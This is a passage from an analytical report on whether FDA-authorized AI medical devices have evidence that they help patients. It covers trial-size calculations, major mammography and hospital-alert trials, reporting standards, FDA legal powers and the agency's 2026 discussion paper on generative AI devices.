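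Sepsis ImmunoScore is a more relevant example because the FDA did authorize it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Could an Effective AI Sepsis Tool Soon Be Widely Commercially Available?*, researchers evaluated it in an observational study at five medical centers. They reported high accuracy and wrote that the tool could potentially improve decisions and outcomes. This fits the 2026 finding well, because the study provided evidence of the tool's accuracy but left its benefit to patients as a possibility.

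Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis that linked 6% of 950 FDA-authorized AI devices to recalls, nearly half of which came within a year of clearance. The FDA uses the word "recall" for corrections, such as a software fix, as well as removals from the market, and a company may make a correction before anybody gets hurt. Ashoo therefore goes too far in writing that these devices caused enough harm for companies to take them off the market. Recalls are direct evidence that some devices had defects, but they don't show whether the devices that worked as designed helped anyone.

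### Which devices need outcome evidence

Scanners with built-in AI are the obvious example of devices for which an outcome trial makes little sense, but the objection to the headline figure also applies to many other devices on the FDA's list. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Harvard Medical School, raised the underlying question in 2025, before the study. He told Liz Carey in *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* that he wanted to ask what level of evidence suits each application "rather than thinking about how we should validate AI in general".

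The objection starts from what the devices do. Lotter's team sorted 1,016 FDA authorizations, covering 736 different devices, by function. About 14% of the devices help to produce data, for example by sharpening an image or guiding a scan. The other 86% analyze data, and 65% of those measure or locate something, for example by outlining an organ or calculating its volume. Together, the devices that help to produce data and those that measure or locate something make up about 70% of the total.

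In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) found that 399 of 1,614 listed authorizations (25%) were for imaging systems such as ultrasound, CT and MRI machines, based on FDA product codes rather than a review of each device.

The next premise is that such devices affect survival too indirectly for a trial to detect the effect. A scanner serves patients with hundreds of conditions, and several people make decisions between the image and the treatment. It would be very hard to test whether even the clot detector in the invented example reduces deaths. If 10% of patients with clots normally died, and the software reduced that to 9.7%, a trial would need about 155,000 such patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference.

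The objection also holds that simpler tests answer the relevant question for these devices. Radiology has had a framework for this since 1991, when Fryback and Thornbury set out six levels for judging diagnostic imaging. *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of 100 commercial products, adapted the levels to AI, and a later review of 173 products, also called *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, used them again. Applied to a bleed detector, they ask:

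1. **Technical efficacy:** Does the software run reliably and give consistent results?
2. **Diagnostic accuracy:** How many bleeds does it find on its own, and how many false alarms does it raise?
3. **Diagnostic thinking:** Do radiologists read scans better with it than without it?
4. **Therapeutic efficacy:** Do doctors treat patients differently?
5. **Patient outcomes:** Do fewer patients die or become disabled?
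6. **Societal efficacy:** Are the benefits worth the cost?

*Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, another adaptation, treats each level as a foundation for the next, so there is little point in testing outcomes for software that fails on accuracy. It adds a seventh level, which covers whether the system works at the hospital that wants to use it. Michigan's test of Epic's model was close to this kind of check.

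For some devices the lower levels may be enough. Software that reconstructs MRI images from a faster scan works if radiologists can read the new images as well as the old ones. According to *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, studies in which radiologists read the images are well suited to testing this. The paper scores visual appeal separately from diagnostic quality, because an attractive image can still be worse for diagnosis.

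If all these premises hold, a device without an outcome trial may still have all the evidence it should have. The 0.2% figure would then cover both devices that need outcome trials and a larger number that do not.

I think much of this is right, but a device's function is only a rough guide to how much evidence it needs.

An incorrect measurement can change a patient's treatment. Doctors use the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat to help decide who gets an implanted defibrillator, so if software measures it wrongly, a patient could miss out on a needed implant or have unnecessary surgery. According to Carey, 84% of the devices in the taxonomy help assess patients, for instance by diagnosing or monitoring them, and many of those assessments lead to treatment decisions.

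Researchers can also test whether a device benefits patients when a change in deaths is hard to detect. A trial can measure disability or hospital admissions, which are often more common than deaths. Researchers can also combine evidence from separate studies. If earlier trials have shown that a treatment works better when it starts sooner, a study showing that an alert speeds up treatment is good evidence of benefit. This reasoning holds only if the patients in the studies are similar. For example, clots that only software can find may be smaller than those in the treatment trials, and treating them may do less good.

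Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies AI in health care, proposed that the FDA focus on predictive performance in representative data that is new to the system. He made the proposal in written testimony to the House Oversight Committee in December 2025, eight months before the study, and argued that it would speed up reviews and help smaller companies (Obermeyer, 2025, *Obermeyer Written Testimony*). Such a test could well have revealed the Epic model's poor performance. It would not show whether doctors ignore an accurate tool, so somebody else would have to check for that after clearance.

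The table below lists the evidence that each group of devices in Lotter's taxonomy plausibly needs. The shares come from Carey's figures, and the last column is a judgment based on the arguments above.

| Device type | Approximate share of 736 devices | What could go wrong | Evidence it plausibly needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces or improves images, or guides a scan | 14% | A clear image hides or distorts disease | Comparison of radiologists' readings with and without the AI |
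| Measures or outlines | 56% | A wrong number leads to the wrong treatment | Agreement with experts or a reference test at several hospitals, plus outcome evidence if the number largely decides treatment |
| Triage alerts | 11% | Staff ignore the alert or would have acted just as fast | Accuracy, then a prospective study of time to treatment, with outcomes if the benefit of speed is uncertain |
| Detection, diagnosis, prediction and other analysis | 19% | False alarms, unnecessary treatment or no change in care | Accuracy on new patients, then a trial that measures patient outcomes |

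Early warnings based on health records, such as sepsis alerts, belong in the last row. The case for outcome trials of these warnings is particularly strong because their whole purpose is to make staff act sooner. They are rare on the FDA's list, where Lotter's team found only three devices that used health records as their main input. Epic's model would therefore be an unusual example even if the FDA had cleared it.

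Accepting the objection would shrink the gap but not eliminate it. If the devices in the study have a similar mix of functions, removing all those that produce, measure or outline would leave about 400 of the 1,357. At most three of those, or less than 1%, would have had patient-centered trials.

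## The proposal for prospective trials before and after clearance

Abulibdeh and colleagues want AI devices to go through staged testing, as new drugs do. They would apply the same stages to every AI device, including the scanners and measuring tools for which an outcome trial would often be of little use.

### The three phases

| Phase | Timing | Required study | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
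| 0 | Before clearance | Retrospective validation on diverse, representative data, with mandatory reporting of patients' demographics | No minimum standard of evidence before clearance |
| 1 | Around clearance | Prospective study of at least 500 patients at one or more sites, in real clinical workflows, with safety and usability endpoints chosen in advance | Existing trials are too small to detect meaningful effects |
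| 2 | After clearance | Outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centers, with patient-centered endpoints and planned subgroup analyses | Almost no data on patient outcomes |

Many makers already do part of Phase 0, as mlHealth 360 did for its bleed detector. The new requirements would be diverse data and compulsory demographic reporting. Abulibdeh and colleagues support this phase by pointing out that 97.5% of devices have no registered prospective trial. That figure better supports Phase 1, because more retrospective testing would not change it.

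In Phase 1, doctors and nurses would use the device on new patients, so researchers could see whether staff ignore its alerts or find that it slows them down. The timing is a little unclear, because the article calls this phase "peri-clearance" while a summary in AuntMinnie puts the 500-patient studies before clearance. Companies would care about the difference, because a study that has to finish before clearance delays sales. The researchers suggest that grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the FDA could help pay for this phase.

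A British research program called AIMS has already followed roughly this order. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the team first tested an AI system on past mammograms from five screening services, then ran a prospective feasibility study of the system in use.

Phase 2 is the most ambitious, and the researchers want its results broken down by sex, age, race, language, other illnesses and geography.

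### Whether 500 and 2,000 patients are enough

Abulibdeh and colleagues defend the 500-patient minimum as "not an arbitrary standard" on the grounds that most current trials enroll fewer patients. The size of current trials does not establish how many patients a study needs. They justify the 2,000-patient minimum by citing the standard of evidence for new drugs. They give no sample-size calculation for either number.

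Five hundred patients should be plenty for finding usability problems, but they give a rougher estimate of accuracy. If one in ten patients has a bleed, the study includes 50 bleeds, and a measured sensitivity of 87% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Rare harms are harder to detect. If a device seriously harms one patient in 500, a study of this size has more than a one-in-three chance of including no cases.

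For an outcome trial with two equal groups, or arms, statisticians commonly estimate the necessary size with this formula:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 is the share of patients who have the outcome without the device, and p2 is the share who have it with the device. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

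Suppose 5% of patients normally die and the device reduces that to 4%. The first term is 2.8², or 7.84. The term in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0384 = 0.0859, and the squared difference is 0.0001, so their ratio is 859. The trial therefore needs 7.84 × 859, or about 6,700, patients per arm.

A trial of 2,000 patients has only 1,000 per arm, enough to reliably detect a fall in mortality from 5% to about 2.6%. To achieve that, the device would have to prevent almost half of all deaths, which few diagnostic tools could plausibly do. If the true fall were from 5% to 4%, the trial would have only about a 19% chance of detecting it, and people could easily conclude from a nonsignificant result that a useful device did nothing.

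The table applies the formula to a device that prevents one death in five.

| Deaths without the device | Deaths with the device | Patients needed per arm | Death rate that 1,000 per arm could reliably distinguish from the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 1,440 | 15.2% |
| 10% | 8% | 3,210 | 6.6% |
| 5% | 4% | 6,730 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 352,000 | None, even if nobody died |

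Rarer outcomes require larger trials. The formula is only approximate when there are just a handful of deaths, but the pattern holds. A minimum of 2,000 patients suits common outcomes much better than rare ones. If 20% of patients normally return to hospital and the device reduces that to 15%, about 900 patients per arm are enough.

A review of trials supports the idea that 2,000 patients is low for measuring mortality. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, estimated that researchers would need 8,262 patients in total to detect whether continuous monitoring of vital signs reduced deaths by a fifth. The relevant trials together had 927. Continuous monitoring doesn't necessarily involve AI, but the statistical problem is the same.

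The subgroup analyses require an even larger trial. If patients who speak little English make up a tenth of a 2,000-patient trial, each arm has 100 of them. At a 5% death rate, about five would die without the device. Even if the device prevented all five deaths, the trial would need about 150 such patients per arm, according to the formula.

Testing whether a device works better for one group than another is even harder. In a trial that is half women, detecting a difference between the sexes as large as the device's overall effect takes about four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect. For the fall from 5% to 4%, that means about 27,000 patients per arm. For small groups, comparing accuracy in Phase 0 is more realistic, because researchers can deliberately collect many stored scans from each group.

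A fixed minimum gives companies an obvious target, even though Abulibdeh and colleagues write "at least" 2,000, which allows larger trials. It would probably be better to require each maker to name the outcome and the smallest worthwhile benefit, and to enroll enough patients to detect that benefit.

### What MASAI established

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI shows how large a trial can become when its main outcome is rare. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Because they assigned each woman separately, a method called individual randomization, the two groups should be alike except in how radiologists read their mammograms.

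In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers in total. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

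MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. The result makes it unlikely that AI support raises the interval cancer rate by 20% or more, but it does not establish that AI support lowers the rate, because the confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

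That finding is still useful because the AI group needed 44% less screen reading. Radiologists also found a larger share of the cancers in that group (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the investigators did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the extra cancers could be overdiagnosed.

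By the formula above, a trial would need almost 600,000 women per arm to confirm a fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. A country could run such a trial only through a national screening program, and a trial measuring breast cancer deaths might have to be larger or last much longer.

### Current mammography trials

Researchers at UCLA and UC Davis lead PRISM, which UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* describes as the first large randomized trial of AI in US breast screening. It tests Transpara, the product also tested in the MASAI trial. The team plans to include about 400,000 mammograms over two years, according to UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing the use of artificial intelligence* (2026). A computer randomly assigns each mammogram to a radiologist working with or without the software, and the radiologist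 makes the final decision either way.

PRISM's primary outcomes are cancer detection and the share of women called back for more tests. The team will track interval cancers, a secondary outcome, through cancer registries. PRISM would therefore probably not count as a patient-centered trial under the rule Abulibdeh and colleagues used, even though it is about 200 times the size of their Phase 2 minimum. Hannah Milch, one of PRISM's leaders, calls the interval cancer rate one of the best available measures of whether screening works.

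Milch justifies the trial with the history of computer-aided detection, older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. More than 90% of US imaging centers were using it by 2016, after early experiments had led to FDA clearance and insurance coverage. Large studies then found that it increased callbacks and made readings less accurate.

England launched a bigger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that researchers will assess mammograms at 30 sites to see whether AI can help find cancers earlier.

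### Trials that measured deaths

Researchers led by Columbia University have completed a trial in which death was a main outcome. Their tool, CONCERN, estimates a patient's risk from how often and when nurses check on the patient and write notes, because nurses watch a patient more closely when they are worried. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the tool updates the risk every hour and shows it to the care team as green, yellow or red.

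The researchers used cluster randomization, which assigns whole groups of patients, such as everyone on a ward, to the tool or to usual care. This makes sense for an alert because if doctors saw scores for only half of their patients, what they learned might change how they treated the rest.

Randomizing wards instead of individual patients requires a larger sample, because patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so each extra patient adds less information. Statisticians therefore multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per ward and the ICC (intracluster correlation coefficient) measures how similar their outcomes are. With 100 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.01, the sample size roughly doubles, and a trial to detect a fall in an event rate from 5% to 4% would need about 13,400 patients per arm.

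CONCERN's trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. Liu reports in *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation* that the risk of death at any given moment was 36% lower in the CONCERN group (95% confidence interval, 22% to 47%). The team first reported that hospital stays were 11% shorter, but after a correction the adjusted figure is about 4%, according to Yin and colleagues.

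Patients in the CONCERN group were also about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. This may mean that doctors acted sooner, though in another trial it might look like harm. Yin and colleagues warn against judging such transfers as good or bad without also looking at deaths. Anyone choosing a hospital outcome for a Phase 2 trial would face the same problem.

A 36% fall is very large for a warning system, and other trials are less encouraging. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomized trials of hospital surveillance tools. Their main analysis of tools based on predictive models gave an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with a range from 0.61 to 2.31, so the tools could have prevented many deaths or contributed to some. That analysis left out CONCERN, whose trial included intensive care as well as ordinary wards. CONCERN's true benefit may well be smaller than the first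 estimate, which no other team has yet replicated elsewhere.

An earlier trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), tested software that reads heart tracings and warns doctors about hospital patients at high risk of dying. It included 15,965 patients, which is also close to the number the formula suggests, and met its primary outcome.

Hospitals that want to use a tool at every site can run a stepped-wedge trial. All sites start with usual care and then switch to the tool a few at a time, in random order. Researchers compare sites that have switched with sites that haven't, and adjust for changes over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial of this kind in acute stroke care.

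The random order protects against a common error in simple before-and-after studies, where any other change during the same months can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) explain this problem in their plan for a stepped-wedge study, *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes an evaluation by Verma and colleagues in which deaths fell after a hospital introduced a tool. When the researchers added a comparison group, the estimate became too imprecise to rule out that the tool had no effect.

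### Smaller trials in high-risk patients

A trial can be much smaller if it enrolls patients who are likely to have the outcome. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, researchers used AI to score mammograms that radiologists had read as normal. They invited women with scores in the top 6.9% to take part and randomly assigned participants to receive either an MRI scan or no MRI, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. The primary endpoint combined interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes.

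The trial included 1,315 women, fewer than the Phase 2 minimum. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without an MRI had one of these cancers, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 in the MRI group. By the formula, about 520 women per arm would have been enough to detect a difference that large.

This result is strong evidence for giving an MRI to women the AI selects, but weaker evidence for the AI itself. Every woman in the trial had a high AI score, so the investigators did not compare AI selection with another selection method, such as breast density. The MRI scans found the cancers, and some of the benefit might have appeared with a different method.

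Trials in very ill hospital patients have a similar advantage. A study of 23,132 high-risk inpatients at 11 hospitals linked AI alerts to a fall in mortality from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. An individually randomized trial could detect a difference of that size with about 1,300 patients per arm. The 11-hospital study does not seem to have been randomized, so other changes in care may explain part of the fall.

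### Cost and delay

Companies have little reason to pay for large trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that trials bring little immediate return and that investors in AI startups care much more about FDA clearance than about proof of benefit. Makers of similar devices could also benefit from a successful trial without sharing its cost.

The mammography trials show that large trials can be cheap per patient. PRISM has $16 million from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a US research funder, or about $40 per mammogram. EDITH has a budget of £10 million, or about £14 per woman. The costs are low partly because the women are having mammograms anyway. A trial that has to recruit sick patients one by one and follow them at home would cost far more per person.

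The total cost is still a problem. If each of the roughly 400 devices in the study's list that plausibly need outcome evidence had a trial as expensive as PRISM, the trials would cost about $6.4 billion. It would make more sense to run one large trial for each clinical task, perhaps with several competing products, and then require later products to match the accuracy of those that worked. Public funders would probably have to pay for many of these trials, as NIH did for CONCERN, unless insurers began to reward proven devices.

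Trials can also delay useful tools. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results almost five years later. If a tool saves lives, patients who go without it during those years miss that benefit.

The proposal partly avoids this by putting the largest trial after clearance. The authors told AuntMinnie that they were not calling for slower innovation. Only Phases 0 and 1 could delay a sale, and a busy emergency department might enroll a 500-patient study in a few weeks if the condition is common.

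If a device is tested only after clearance, patients may use an ineffective or harmful product in the meantime. Waiting can also make the trial harder to run. Once most hospitals have bought a tool, few will agree to switch it off for a comparison group, and the maker has less to gain from a trial that might go badly. The best time for an outcome trial is probably during the first rollout. Hospitals rarely install software everywhere on the same day, so choosing the order of installation at random would add little delay.

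### Software that changes during a trial

Abulibdeh and colleagues also admit that the version of a device tested in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. This happened to the version of Transpara tested in MASAI, because the FDA has since cleared a newer one.

A later study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared the two versions on past mammograms. The new version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the old one. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the figures were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update was therefore better only at flagging cancers that radiologists were already finding.

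These results suggest, but don't prove, that MASAI's main finding still applies. In MASAI, a score of 10 meant that two radiologists read the mammogram. If an update gives that score to different women, it changes who gets a second reader. A maker could check this fairly quickly by running the old and new versions on the same stored scans and comparing which women would get a second reader.

A trial also tests a way of working, such as having one radiologist read lower-risk mammograms, which can outlast any single version of the software. Small updates may need only a comparison on stored data. If an update changes what the software shows or which patients it covers, a new prospective study would be more reasonable. Shroff recommends version tracking because hospitals need to know whether they are running the version that researchers tested.

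### Patients whom trials leave out

Even a large trial may reveal little about patients it excluded. The 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found almost always excluded children. They also often excluded people who did not speak English and people with mental impairments, particularly in neurology. Co-author Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that such patients "still show up in your emergency department."

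Some exclusions are reasonable. A maker that sells a bleed detector only for patients aged 22 or over doesn't need to test it on children, as long as hospitals don't use it on them. The researchers note that investigators exclude pregnant women for safety and because changes in the body during pregnancy could affect a device's readings. But doctors may use the same imaging and heart-monitoring devices in obstetric emergencies.

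The safety argument is fairly weak for software that only reads a scan the patient needs anyway. The software adds no radiation, and a radiologist can still read the scan as usual. The risk is that a wrong result changes treatment, which is a reason to study these patients carefully before relying on the tool. Interpreters and translated consent forms would remove much of the barrier for people who don't speak English.

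Investigators who randomize whole wards or individual mammograms within routine care may be able to include nearly everyone who comes in. They can also run trials outside large academic hospitals. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* describes a trial at federally funded community clinics. The trial randomly assigns patients to AI eye screening at the clinic or to the usual referral to an eye specialist, and measures how many get screened and diagnosed.

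Including these patients lets researchers notice large problems and combine results from several trials, but it does not guarantee a clear answer about each group, as the subgroup calculation showed.

### What the reporting standards add

Abulibdeh and colleagues want journals and funders to enforce two reporting standards for AI trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, the plan researchers write before a trial starts. CONSORT-AI covers the article that reports the results. Both are 2020 extensions of checklists for clinical trials in general.

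Under the AI versions, researchers have to report details that an ordinary trial report could omit. They must state which version of the software they used, how they selected its input data, what they did when the data were poor or missing, and how staff used the output. They must also report any analysis of the software's errors. A hospital could then tell whether a trial tested the version it plans to buy and whether its own staff would use the tool in the same way.

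For example, the supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024), a paper on the CONCERN trial, contains a CONSORT checklist with extra columns for AI studies, cluster randomization and pragmatic trials (which test a tool under everyday conditions).

The standards can also expose selective reporting. If a protocol lists death as the primary endpoint but the article leads with faster alerts, a reader can compare the two and see the switch. Readers can make this comparison only if the protocol is public, which is one reason the proposal also includes compulsory registration. Neither standard requires a patient-centered endpoint or a minimum number of patients, so researchers can fully comply with both in a trial that measures only accuracy.

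## What the FDA can require and how industry answers

Few companies will run the trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues propose unless the FDA, Congress or their customers insist. As of early December 2026, neither the FDA, its parent the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), nor the main device trade groups appear to have replied publicly to the study.

Asked about the earlier analysis of AI device recalls, an HHS spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) in September 2025 that the department "is not able to confirm" the numbers but remained committed to safe and effective devices. The American Hospital Association gave the same study more weight, suggesting in *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that health care leaders examine clinical validation more closely.

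None of the statements below is a reply to the August 2026 study. They come from FDA consultations and press interviews on overlapping questions.

### When the FDA can ask for clinical data

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can ask a 510(k) applicant for clinical data if the new device differs technologically from its predicate and the agency considers the data necessary. In a 2023 draft guidance, the FDA described four situations in which it might ask:

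- The new device has different indications for use.
- It has technological differences that could affect safety or effectiveness.
- Laboratory testing cannot settle whether the two devices are equivalent.
- The predicate turns out to carry a new or greater risk.

The FDA estimated in 2014 that it needed clinical data for fewer than one in ten 510(k) applications. The data don't have to come from a trial, since a company can sometimes use existing patient records or a study in which doctors read stored scans.

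Another part of the Act limits what the FDA can ask for. In 1997 Congress told the FDA to consider the "least burdensome" way for a company to show equivalence. In 2012 Congress added that the FDA may request only the minimum information that would support a decision.

Suppose an FDA reviewer wants the maker of a new bleed detector to show that its alerts reduce deaths, which the maker of the older predicate device never showed. The reviewer has to decide whether the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and an accuracy test is usually enough to decide that. The company could reasonably object that an outcome trial goes well beyond the minimum needed. The FDA can therefore demand clinical data, but this power is poorly suited to finding out whether a whole family of similar devices helps patients.

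Special controls give the FDA more freedom to set requirements. The Act's examples include performance standards, patient registries and guidelines on clinical data for 510(k) applications. The FDA could use special controls to require outcome evidence for an entire type of device, and later makers would have to supply it no matter what their predicates had shown.

So far the agency has asked for less. Scaida BrainCT-ICH belongs to a type of software that alerts doctors to urgent scans. The FDA's special controls for that type require makers to show that their software provides effective triage, such as faster review of urgent scans. Faster review is a measure of process rather than patient outcomes, and the FDA cleared Scaida based on a test with 294 stored scans.

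The FDA would normally have to propose the change and take public comments, one device type at a time, to add an outcome requirement to an existing type. Adding one is easier when a company files a De Novo request, because the agency is then writing the controls for the first time. Few AI devices come through De Novo, but each could set the requirements for many later devices of the same type.

The law already favors clinical studies for class III devices. But very few AI devices have premarket approval, so nearly all of the practical dispute concerns class II.

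### What compulsory pre-registration would add

Abulibdeh and colleagues mainly ask regulators to require pre-registration of prospective trials for all class II and class III AI devices before clearance.

Part of this duty already exists. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors to register most controlled health-outcome trials of FDA-regulated devices within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The law exempts small feasibility trials but not trials of lower-risk devices, so the duty is somewhat wider than the lawyer at Epstein Becker Green suggested. A company that files a 510(k) must also certify that it has complied and give any registration numbers it has. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling anyone.

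The legal duty doesn't cover tests on stored scans, and it probably doesn't cover most accuracy studies in which the software has no influence on care. When a trial it does cover tests a device that the FDA hasn't yet cleared or approved, ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the entry private until the FDA does so, unless the sponsor agrees to release it earlier. If the trial goes badly and the company drops the product, the entry may never become public.

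Public pre-registration would fix this. Anyone could see which endpoint a company chose before it knew the results, and whether it later abandoned the trial. Researchers repeating the August count could look for trials directly instead of searching 510(k) summaries for registration numbers.

How much more the request would achieve depends on what it means. If it requires companies to register any trial they run, it would not affect the 1,323 of 1,357 devices that, by the study's count, had no trial. mlHealth 360 could have complied fully and sold Scaida on the same evidence.

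If the request means that every device must have a registered trial, it would require makers to run trials. This reading fits the researchers' three-phase proposal better, but it would cost far more to carry out. The FDA's list grew by 257 devices between the study's count and September 2026. If each had needed a 500-patient study, their makers would have had to enroll about 128,500 people. Unless the rule also specified the endpoint, those studies could all measure accuracy instead of patient outcomes.

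Congress would probably have to act to change the trial registration rules or to require a trial for every class II device. The 2007 law defines which trials sponsors must register and when entries for uncleared devices become public, so the FDA cannot change those terms alone. Requiring a trial for every class II device would conflict with the least burdensome rule. The agency could require trials for some of these devices through special controls, but it would have to set those controls for many types of device.

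A smaller change might be more useful per dollar. The FDA could require every 510(k) summary to give the registration number of any trial of the device, or to state that no trial has measured patient outcomes. The agency already sets the contents of these summaries by regulation, so it could probably do this without Congress. A hospital could then check within a minute whether a device had been tested for its effect on patient outcomes, without the large search that Abulibdeh and colleagues needed.

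### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA's most recent ideas about evidence concern a different group of products, devices that use generative AI. They appear in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not set expectations about evidence in future applications, and does not address whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

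An HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that uses a large language model in December 2025. Innolitics also describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, which may be why HHS does not count it. Either way, the clearance came after the study's cutoff.

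Companies are preparing products that the paper would cover. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given breakthrough designation, a status for promising devices, to chest X-ray tools from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary. The tools interpret the X-rays and draft the reports.

#### How the FDA would rate risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

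1. **Non-directive information**, such as a score for a patient's future risk of heart disease.
2. **Action-directing information**, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. **Supervised action**, in which the software acts under a health professional's oversight.
4. **Fully autonomous action**, with no such oversight.

The other axis is how badly a wrong output could harm a patient if someone relied on it. Software that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would rank lower than software that ordered clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both had the same supervision.

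The agency would judge a function by what it does rather than how its maker labels it. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. It is also considering a higher rating for functions that measure something, because users often cannot check the result. That seems right, since a doctor can look again at a scan that software has flagged but may have no quick way to notice that a measurement of heart function is wrong.

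Companies can't yet tell from the grid how much evidence they need. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not matched regions of the grid to particular tests, or to classes I, II and III. Abulibdeh and colleagues framed their request by class, so it would be hard to combine with the grid as they stand.

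#### Benchmarking

Ordinary device software accepts a limited range of inputs, so a maker can test it on a representative sample. A chatbot may receive any question, and the FDA writes that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency therefore borrows from medical training, in which young doctors take exams and then practice under supervision, without being tested on every possible case.

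Benchmarking corresponds to the exams. The maker would test the finished product, rather than the underlying model, on up to ten elements chosen according to its use and risk. These include recognizing emergencies, staying within the product's intended scope, calculating doses and expressing uncertainty. Sending too many or too few people to the emergency room would count against a product.

One element the FDA is considering covers performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy. None of the 34 trials in the August study reported results by language, so this would be more than makers of existing devices usually supply.

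Device makers would choose their methods and passing scores in advance. The experts who grade the answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA would expect the same independence if a language model did the grading.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the new vocabulary helps. She argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do. She also points out that passing scores should follow from the requirements a company sets when it designs a product, but that the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for software whose output varies.

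#### Clinical confirmation

A product that passes its benchmarks may still fail with real patients and staff, so the FDA would also want clinical confirmation. The paper offers five methods for this. The judgments in the last column below about what each method could establish are not the FDA's.

| Method | How it works | Could it show that patients do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes information from past patients | No, because their care is already over |
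| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a working clinic, but its output does not reach the people giving care | No, because the output cannot affect care |
| Standardized patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | No, because nobody is ill |
| Clinician adjudication | Doctors judge the device's output on real cases | Only indirectly, if earlier research shows that such advice helps |
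| Prospective study | Researchers follow new patients, sometimes in a randomized trial | Yes, if it measures outcomes and has a fair comparison group |

The FDA states that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". A company could therefore complete the whole process without measuring a patient-centered outcome.

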